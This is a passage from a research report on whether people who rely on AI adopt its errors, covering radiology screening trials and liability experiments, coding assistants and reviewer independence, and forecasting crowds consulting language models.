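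An invented example shows how someone can underweight the AI and still be swayed too much by it. A radiologist examines two patients and puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 2 for each. The AI then gives both patients a score that is nine times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. If she treated that score as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would multiply her odds by nine. She gives it half weight, with b at 0.5 and d at 1. Because the weights apply on a logarithmic scale, she multiplies her odds by the square root of nine, which raises them to 3 to 2, or 60%, for both patients.

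For patient A, the radiologist had already noticed the shadow that led to the AI's score, and had discounted it because he had no cough or fever. The score adds little to what she knew, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5. For patient B, she had overlooked the shadow, and her suspicion came from his medical history. The score is entirely new information to her, so it should multiply her odds by the full factor of nine.

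| | Her estimate alone | Her estimate with AI | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 33% | 60% | 43% |
| Patient B | 33% | 60% | 82% |

She adjusts her estimate too much for patient A and too little for patient B. If she orders treatment whenever the probability exceeds 50%, the AI causes her to make a mistake with patient A that she would not have made alone. Telling her to trust the AI more would make this worse, because giving its prediction full weight would put her estimate for patient A at 82%. She needs to learn when the AI's prediction reflects information she already has, but she can't tell that from a probability alone.

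Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who only underweighted the AI's prediction would still diagnose better with it than without it. Double counting can make her diagnose worse, which explains their unusual recommendation that most cases go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. When the AI is very confident, its own answer is usually good, and a radiologist's time adds cost but little accuracy. When the AI is uncertain, its prediction tends to mislead the radiologist, so she does better without it. The researchers calculate that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

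This arrangement would protect independent judgment only on the cases radiologists read alone. They would catch the AI's errors there at their unaided rate, but nobody would catch its errors on the cases it decides alone. The plan therefore depends on confident AI errors being rare. A Norwegian study, described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), gives some idea of how rare they might be in breast screening. The study proposed that AI read every scan first and radiologists read only those it rates as high-risk. Applied to 30,724 past examinations, this could have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

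The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also has limits. It used an academic AI model from 2019. Because many lung conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. They would therefore have counted a radiologist who correctly disagreed with that opinion as mistaken.

### What happens in real screening programmes

AI errors made up nearly half of the Nottingham test set. In a screening programme, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, a radiologist might read scans for days without seeing a cancer that the AI has missed. Such errors might be harder to notice because they are rare, a possibility discussed later in connection with vigilance, but their rarity also means they do less harm in total.

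The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Summarising the earlier results, Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

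Screening with AI could find more cancers overall and still miss more of the dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) addresses this concern by reporting the trial's final count of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test only whether AI made the rate substantially worse, and it did not. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

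The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The reported rates imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been found one screening round early, which could be valuable, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

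MASAI is good evidence that this way of using AI is at least as safe as standard screening over two years, but it doesn't show whether radiologists became worse at catching the AI's errors. The table uses a hypothetical 400 cancers, of which the AI marks 340 and leaves 60 unmarked. It shows how many the radiologists might find in three situations, with totals chosen to match the sensitivities in the trial.

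| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI if the catch rate falls | Found with AI if the catch rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 that the AI marks | 258 | 313 | 286 |
| 60 that it leaves unmarked | 36 | 9 | 36 |
| All 400 | 294 | 322 | 322 |

In the middle situation the catch rate falls from 60% to 15%, and in the last it doesn't change. The trial's sensitivity would be 80.5% in both. To tell the two situations apart, researchers would have to know which cancers the AI had left unmarked in each group, including the group whose radiologists never saw its marks.

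Even that comparison would mix any change in radiologists' judgment with the effect of having fewer readers. A cancer that the AI overlooked would often have gone to a single radiologist, whereas two would have examined it in the standard group. Radiologists in the AI group might therefore catch fewer such cancers even if no one's judgment had changed.

Suppose the AI leaves one cancer unmarked for every 1,000 women screened. If radiologists' catch rate for those cancers fell by as much as it did in Nottingham, they would miss about 32 more cancers per 100,000 women. That loss is smaller than the gain in MASAI, where screening with AI found about 140 more per 100,000. The loss in a real programme might be smaller still. Without AI, the Nottingham readers were so suspicious that they recalled about four in five of the healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked. Readers in a real programme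 must clear almost everyone, so even without AI they would probably catch fewer than 71% of the unmarked cancers, and their catch rate would have less room to fall.

Sánchez warns against taking too much comfort from this imbalance. Large trials support the benefits of AI in screening, while the evidence of harm comes from small experiments, partly because researchers usually design trials to detect benefit. Trials of catch rates are missing, and they could have shown that the problem is serious or that it is trivial.

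### A legal reason to agree

Besides judging the image, radiologists have to consider what happens if they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong. Bernstein's group at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one and a lung cancer in the other. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

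In the brain case, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. It was 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, according to Bettelheim's Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and the radiologist had not.

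Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Among those told that the AI had also missed the bleed, half sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were also told how often its "normal" results were wrong. The same happened when the AI had contradicted the radiologist. According to AZmed, which sells radiology software, 72.9% of jurors in the brain case found the radiologist liable when they knew nothing about the AI's reliability, compared with 48.8% when they learned that half of its alarms were false.

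These results give radiologists a reason to follow the AI, mainly when it flags a possible problem. Ignoring a correct mark looks very bad in court, whereas ordering an unnecessary scan rarely leads to a lawsuit. The likely result is defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests to protect themselves. Radiologists would then converge on the AI's false alarms. The pressure to share its misses is weaker, since an AI that agreed with the radiologist lowered the share of jurors against the radiologist by only about six percentage points compared with no AI.

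Jurors who read a short description alone may decide differently from a jury that hears experts and deliberates, and Sánchez classes the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. But the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues hints that records matter. The radiologists believed in one session that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that they would be deleted. When the AI wrongly called a healthy patient abnormal, the radiologists agreed with it 86.0% of the time if the results would be kept and 80.5% if they would be deleted. When the AI missed a cancer, they agreed with it 33.0% and 26.7% of the time, respectively, but that difference could be due to chance. No one could have sued these radiologists over an experiment, so a permanent record may have a larger effect in a hospital.

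## Do programmers take over the mistakes of coding assistants?

Experiments have shown that programmers do hand in mistakes that came from their coding assistants. But programmers working without one leave many of the same flaws in their code, so estimates of the assistant's effect range from a large rise in certain security flaws to no detectable change. The evidence is weakest on whether people who review AI-written code notice its errors, a question that matters more each year.

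A programmer's mistake can affect more people than a radiologist's, which affects one patient. It stays in the software, where it can affect every user and where later programmers and AI tools may copy it.

### How one wrong assumption passes every check

Suppose an online shop gives refunds within 14 days of delivery. A programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that checks whether a customer can still get a refund. The assistant writes one that counts the 14 days from the order date. The function is short, runs, and looks like what she asked for, so she accepts it.

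She then asks for tests, and the assistant writes two. A customer who ordered on 1 March must get a refund on 10 March and must not get one on 20 March. Both tests pass. A colleague reviewing the change reads in the assistant's summary that the function allows refunds within 14 days of the order, and he confirms that the code does this. Later, a customer whose parcel arrived on 12 March asks for a refund on 20 March, and the shop wrongly refuses.

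The code went through three checks, but nobody compared it with the shop's terms. The reviewer might have caught the error if, before reading the summary, he had asked himself when the 14 days should start.

The example depends on a fact about the shop because current models rarely get ordinary date arithmetic wrong. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, including a leap-year error, and found all five bugs in every run. For bugs that required knowledge of the business to recognise, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and said the function was correct.

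Tests that a model writes from faulty code often treat the fault as correct behavior. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of such tests exposed the bug by failing on the faulty code and passing on the corrected version. Others did the reverse, which is worse than having no test, because they fail when someone fixes the bug. In an example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a faulty function treated two matching pieces of text as different, and the generated test passed only if it did so.

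AI-written tests can also be much better than human ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 69% of 29 real bugs, while human-written tests detected 17.2%. But the human tests were general-purpose, whereas the AI tests were meant for use when a programmer fixes a bug, and the model was given relevant context. A model can write good tests when it has good information about what the code should do, but in the refund example it had only its own wrong assumption.

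### The first security experiments

Security flaws suit this kind of research because code can work as its author intended and still be unsafe. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, was available to 33 of the participants but not to the other 14. On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure code more often than people without it.

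The clearest example of programmers taking over the assistant's mistakes was a task that involved adding a name to a database. Pasting the name directly into the database command is unsafe, because an attacker can enter a command instead of a name, which is known as SQL injection. The safe method keeps the name separate from the command. The assistant often suggested the unsafe method, and 12 of the 33 people who used the assistant (36%) submitted code open to the attack, compared with 1 of the 14 who worked without it (7%).

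People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people who had the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted it less, and 87% of secure answers involved substantial edits to its suggestions. But the control group was small, and the assistant's effect across all five tasks fell just short of statistical significance.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a smaller effect in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and randomly chose who would receive suggestions from a Codex model. Students with suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In their programs, 63% of the bugs were in code they wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted. This split doesn't show that the suggestions were safer, because it also depends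 on how much of the code came from each source.

The two experiments probably had different results partly because their tasks differed. Sandoval's task was in C, and so was the one task on which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm. Sandoval's students also had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests, whereas Perry's participants had two hours for everything.

### What newer assistants changed

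Codex is now obsolete, and a more recent experiment shows a different pattern. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do one task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with their permission. With Copilot, 91% of developers got it working, compared with 45% without it.

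None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, although the researchers had told everyone that they would assess security. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. Nobody in either group made the program check that the certificate matched the server's name. Without this check, an impostor could intercept the connection. Of the 22 developers in each group, 19 without Copilot and 18 with it chose an outdated encryption standard or failed to rule one out.

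Copilot's users therefore shared its omissions, but so did the developers who worked without it. Security without Copilot was so poor that the assistant could hardly have made it worse. Copilot may still have increased the risk, because the number of working programs on the Gmail task rose from 10 to 20, and an insecure program is dangerous mainly once it works well enough to be used.

Few developers realised their code was unsafe. After the Gmail task, five of those without Copilot and two of those with it said their solution was insecure, a difference that could be due to chance. Copilot could have helped more, but only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests. When the researchers later asked it to improve the code for the encrypted connection, it corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing name checks.

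Many programmers now use *coding agents*, which search through a project, edit its files and run tests with little supervision. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested agents running recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave each agent the same task in two versions of a real project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across 20 such tasks, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. When agents instead wrote a new web application alongside unrelated, insecure ones, the share of correct and secure solutions was only 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no other applications.

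Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. The agents often copied flaws they could recognise. When the researchers asked them to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

In these experiments, the model picked up errors from existing code. If a programmer has left a flaw in a project, an agent may repeat it in new code that looks like her own. She would probably find that flaw especially hard to notice, since she has already missed it once. People's errors and the model's can therefore become more alike even if people don't change how they think. But the experiments show only which errors would reach a reviewer, not how many she would catch, because no human reviewed the agents' work.

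### More code to read, and less of it familiar

Sun and colleagues cite Google's figure that agents generate 75% of its new code. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents at work every day. They add that programmers are checking a shrinking share of what agents produce.

Suppose each member of a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a week and review 1,000 lines by a colleague, so two people knew every line, its author and its reviewer. Now suppose agents write three quarters of the code and total output stays the same. Each programmer writes 250 lines herself and has 1,750 unfamiliar lines to check, 750 from her own agent and 1,000 from her colleague. If the team's output doubles and agents still write three quarters of it, she has 3,500 lines to check.

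If she has time to read only her colleague's submission, one person will have examined each agent-written line instead of two. Lines are a crude measure, since some code is routine and needs little thought. But even if output doesn't increase, the team no longer has someone who must think through what the code should do in order to write it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on observing and interviewing 15 professional engineers, describes the same shift in security work. Engineers who used AI thought about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it.

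### Reviewers who see the AI's comments first

AI tools also review code, and their comments can influence which defects a human reviewer finds. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted defects in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers did a third of the reviews without help. For another third, they started from a GPT-4 review that they could edit and extend. For the rest, they started from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect.

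GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers without help. If they had kept everything GPT-4 found and then found half of the remaining defects, matching the unaided median, they would have reported about 71%. They seem to have added very little to the AI's list.

Developers who started from GPT-4's comments tended to stay near the lines it had mentioned, so their reviews were more alike. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code between them, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. They probably found fewer of the defects that GPT-4 hadn't mentioned, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer. Those defects may simply have been hard for people to find too, as with cancers that software misses, but the narrower coverage is a reason to doubt that explanation. In one serious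 defect that GPT-4 missed, a number converter used base 8 instead of the base 16 that hexadecimal numbers require.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would leave fewer defects unmentioned, but reviewers might search less carefully for those that remained. Controlled evidence on this is scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future experiments. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Developers suggested remedies for the other main problems of AI review, such as imprecise comments, but not for this one.

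Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people as they reviewed code with or without a label saying that an AI had written it. The participants spent longer on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly. Developers may also prefer to see the AI's review up front, which puts their independence at risk. In a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred this to asking the AI questions when they needed to, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

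### Finishing the task without learning from it

To reject a wrong suggestion, a programmer has to understand the code well enough to see the error. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using an assistant gets in the way of that understanding. Their randomised trial, run through an Anthropic research programme, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

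Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, while those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill engineers also need to catch an assistant's mistakes. A likely reason is that engineers without the assistant had more practice diagnosing errors. They ran into a median of three during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while those with the assistant ran into a median of one. The assistant did not make engineers significantly faster on average.

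Results varied widely with how engineers used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How engineers used the assistant | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
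| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Engineers who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no assistant, or better. Those who used it mainly to get the work done scored below 40%. Those who repeatedly had it check code had the lowest scores and took the longest. The groups were tiny, and because engineers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in learning.

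The trial measured how much people learned about a new tool in about half an hour. It couldn't measure whether an established skill declined, because no participant was already skilled with Trio. Showing a decline would require testing programmers on something they already did well, then testing them again after months of leaving it to an assistant. This report later covers studies of that kind in other professions. The quiz also didn't include wrong suggestions from an AI, so it didn't measure how many of them people would catch, though the lower scores are a reason to expect that they would catch fewer.

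### Measuring whether a reviewer is independent

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes, so a human reviewer's independence from an AI needs to be tested rather than assumed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found such shared mistakes in a 1986 experiment with programmers. Engineers at the time hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating with one another. In a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independent programs would have. Many of the shared failures came from a few difficult geometric calculations.

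*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Having several versions still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131.

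People and agents may well stumble over the same difficult instructions, but neither experiment compared a person's failures with an agent's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to do that for an AI that writes code and a reviewer who checks it. The method uses two sets of flaws, those the AI produced itself and those that researchers planted from other sources:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the AI's own flaws that the reviewer misses ÷ share of the planted flaws that she misses

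Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the planted flaws but 60% of the AI's own. She misses the AI's flaws twice as often, so the ratio is 2. If the AI puts a flaw in 10% of its changes, she will miss a flaw in 6% of all changes, compared with 3% if her errors were independent of the AI's. This is the excess of joint errors that the error-correlation formula describes, in a form that a company could measure.

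A capable model avoids easy mistakes, so the flaws it leaves may be harder for anyone to see than the planted ones. The ratio would then exceed 1 even for a reviewer who had never seen the AI's work. The ratio can also look reassuring when oversight is failing, because a reviewer so overloaded that she misses 80% of both kinds of flaw has a ratio of 1. Companies would need to look at the two miss rates as well as the ratio, and compare them with the results of other reviewers who check the same code without the AI's comments.

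Ghanem argues that a reviewer's independence depends on how her employer organises the work. If she reads the AI's verdict before forming her own, she is likely to adopt its assumptions, and her ratio should rise. He presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment, but it would be easy to test by having two groups review the same flawed code and showing one group the verdict before they judge it and the other group afterwards. Heavy workloads are another danger, because people who have to approve a constant stream of mostly correct changes tend to stop checking them. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrules the AI with how often the AI is known to be wrong.

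Assigning the review to another team or company doesn't guarantee independence either. The widely used engineering standard IEEE 1012 requires independent checkers to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Two companies can meet that standard and still use the same model. If the second company's reviewers asked the same assistant whether the refund function was correct, it might well repeat the wrong assumption about when the 14 days begin. Ghanem therefore wants the person responsible for the requirement, here whoever sets the shop's refund terms, to decide what the code should do.

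## Are forecasters who use AI becoming wrong together?

Nobody has yet shown that forecasters who use AI are starting to make the same errors, but the tests so far have been too weak to rule it out. In the one large experiment on forecasting with a language model, people who consulted it became more accurate individually. Individual gains don't guarantee a better combined forecast, because an AI can be more accurate than every member of a crowd and still be less accurate than the crowd's average.

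A crowd forecast is usually the mean or median of many people's estimates. On Metaculus, people give the probability that an event will happen, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three people say 40%, 70% and 80%, the plain median is 70%. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

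### When a crowd sees its own guesses

People influence one another's estimates even without AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders occurred in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the average answer of their group of 12 for two questions, every member's answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

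When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's collective answer became barely more accurate. The true value tended to end up toward the edge of the group's narrower range. Anyone who asked such a group for advice might have taken its agreement and confidence as a sign that it was right.

This is homogenisation, but the typical student did learn something from the others, even though the group as a whole gained almost nothing. By Page's diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and crowd error stays the same, average individual error must also fall.

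That helps to explain an experiment that seems to contradict the one in Zurich. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had students in Philadelphia estimate 16 quantities, discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and then estimate again. The second estimates were more alike, and they were significantly more accurate for 12 of the 16 quantities. But these gains were in individual accuracy, which must have improved in Zurich too. The students in Philadelphia also exchanged reasons, whereas those in Zurich saw only numbers.

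Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helps a crowd depends partly on how its members' first estimates are distributed and on how far influence is concentrated in a few members. A model that everyone consults is an extreme case of concentrated influence.

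### A good assistant and a biased one

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) analyzed forecasts from 991 people, who were asked in November 2023 to predict six quantities for the end of that year, including the dollar's value in rubles and the number of commercial flights. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

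People with the good assistant were 24% more accurate than the control group, and people with the biased one were 28% more accurate. The second result is odd because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), the paper's preprint, shows that much of this result came from one question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power. The answer was a very large number, which many people may have confused with Bitcoin's price. The median forecast from users of the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the others, and happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, accuracy improved by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one.

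The biased assistant still helped. The researchers suggest this was because discussing the numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that even a bad forecast can help someone who doesn't know the scale of the answer. The biased assistant's forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, but a person who can't say whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions would still benefit from starting with it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the experiment doesn't establish why the assistant helped.

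Users did not always adopt the assistant's errors. Its forecast of how many migrants would reach Europe by sea was nearly six times the true number, yet its users were about as accurate as the control group on that question. Users had a larger average error than the control group only on the exchange rate question. The assistant's forecast there was 70% too high, and many people could probably have made a reasonable guess without help.

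The researchers also tested whether the assistants made the crowd's forecast, measured as each group's median, less accurate. They found no consistent harm across all six questions. The table leaves out the Bitcoin question and shows errors on a common scale, where lower is better.

| Group | Average individual error | Error of the crowd's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
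| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

People with the biased assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their crowd was less accurate. One would expect this if they had followed the assistant's errors in the same direction, so that their mistakes no longer cancelled out. This is only a hint, because the researchers had not planned to exclude the Bitcoin question, and with it included, the biased assistant's crowd was the most accurate of the three. The paper also does not make entirely clear whether the last column gives the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors. If it is the median of people's errors, we could learn little from it about the crowd's accuracy.

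Six questions are too few to show whether forecasters who use AI become wrong together. Hundreds of people in each group make each crowd's forecast precise, but there are only six crowd forecasts to compare, and dropping one of them reversed the result. The accuracy of a median also measures diversity only indirectly. To find out whether people had adopted a model's errors, researchers would need to ask many questions on which the model was wrong by different amounts and in different directions, and check whether its users' errors followed the same pattern.

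### How much do the models' errors overlap?

Forecasters who consult different models may still share errors, because the models' own errors are correlated. Spiro gave 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% for an event that never happened had an error of +0.7. These errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions on which all three were confident and right.

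At face value, a correlation of 0.77 means three models are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. But when forecasters predict the same yes-or-no event, their errors all depend on whether it happens, which pushes the correlation up even if they have no bias in common. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters each toss a coin to decide whether to say 50% or 90%. Their mistakes about the probability are independent. But both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors measured against the outcomes have a correlation of 0.84.

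Averaging these two forecasters' predictions still improves the expected Brier score, from 0.25 for each alone to 0.23. Someone who knew the true 70% chance would score 0.21, so averaging removes half of the avoidable error. A second model can therefore help much more than one would expect from Spiro's correlation.

Luck probably doesn't explain all of the overlap in the models' errors. Spiro's figures imply that a pair of models shared about 0.125 of squared error per question, while the human crowd's entire Brier score on the same questions was 0.084. If the crowd's forecasts were well calibrated, a better-informed forecaster could have avoided roughly a third or more of the models' shared error. That error may come from missing information rather than a shared bias, because the models saw only each question's title and background, while the crowd could follow the news.

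Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with the human correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 mentioned earlier, but those come from different data. If people had forecast the same 568 events, unexpected outcomes would have affected their errors too, so the gap between people and models would probably have been smaller.

A more direct way to measure redundancy is to remove a model from a team and see how much the score falls. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues did this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), using 113 Metaculus questions and a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Their best team of five forecasts used two from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best achievable score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or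 Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar to each other. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but they suggest that a user gains little by adding a second model that resembles the first.

The same seems to hold when models see one another's work. In an experiment described in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own forecasts. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, this improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

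For a comparison of people and models on the same task, the best evidence comes from outside forecasting. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 models whether news headlines were genuine or altered, and compared their answers with those people had given in an earlier experiment. An altered headline might swap "men" and "women" in a report about who felt better off. The researchers measured how similar two judges were with the *Q-statistic*:

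Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) ÷ (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Each term is a number of headlines. Q is 0 when the two judges' errors are unrelated and approaches 1 as the judges increasingly get the same headlines right and wrong. It averaged 0.855 between models and 0.387 between people. Q tends to be larger than an ordinary correlation; for two equally accurate judges, these averages would correspond to error correlations of about 0.56 and 0.20.

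Each headline was already either genuine or altered when it was judged, so luck about future events can't have inflated these figures, although some headlines may have been hard for everyone. The models are now old, and judging headlines is a different skill from forecasting. Still, people and models answered the same questions, and the models were much more alike than the people were.

### Did ChatGPT move the Metaculus crowd?

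Models can resemble one another without people adopting their errors. Spiro looked for signs of adoption in crowd forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 and its first from February 2023 onward, then used a regression to estimate how far the crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, after allowing for its movement toward the eventual outcome.

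The coefficient for the models' pull was 0.023. When the models' forecast was 40 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about one point toward it, a shift that could easily be chance. But the study had about 23% power, so it would have missed a real effect of this size roughly three times in four. The data are compatible with a pull as large as 0.073, which is more than the crowd's pull toward the truth over the same months (0.061).

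The timing makes the result even harder to interpret. ChatGPT had been out for about two months in February 2023, and probably few forecasters relied on it. The three models whose influence Spiro measured did not yet exist, so no one could have consulted them. The study could have detected an influence only if early ChatGPT users had received similar forecasts and enough of them had followed those forecasts to shift a median. Spiro also found no drop in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but this variance measures how much the crowd's forecast differs from one question to another, so it could have stayed the same even if individual forecasters had become more alike on every question.

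Spiro's last study compared people's errors with the models' by topic. Before ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.87, as mentioned earlier, across only five topics. On questions resolved afterwards, it was −0.28. If people had been absorbing the models' biases, the correlation should have risen. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data, and that forecasters may later have corrected for those biases.

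There is too little data to support that account. The change was not close to statistically significant, and the later figure is based on 60 questions, only six of them about health. The earlier figure depends heavily on the 16 technology questions and falls from 0.87 to 0.55 without them. Luck can also make people's errors resemble the models'. If unusually few of those 16 technology events happened, both people and models would appear to have overestimated how likely such events are, even if neither had a lasting bias.

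### When following a better forecaster hurts the crowd

In the museum example, the model was more accurate than any single planner but less accurate than the average of a hundred independent ones, so relying on it made each planner more accurate but their average less accurate. A crowd gains by copying an AI only if the AI is more accurate than the crowd's average. The models in Spiro's study were less accurate than the human crowd. The best of them had a Brier score of 0.161, about twice the crowd's, though that comparison is now out of date.

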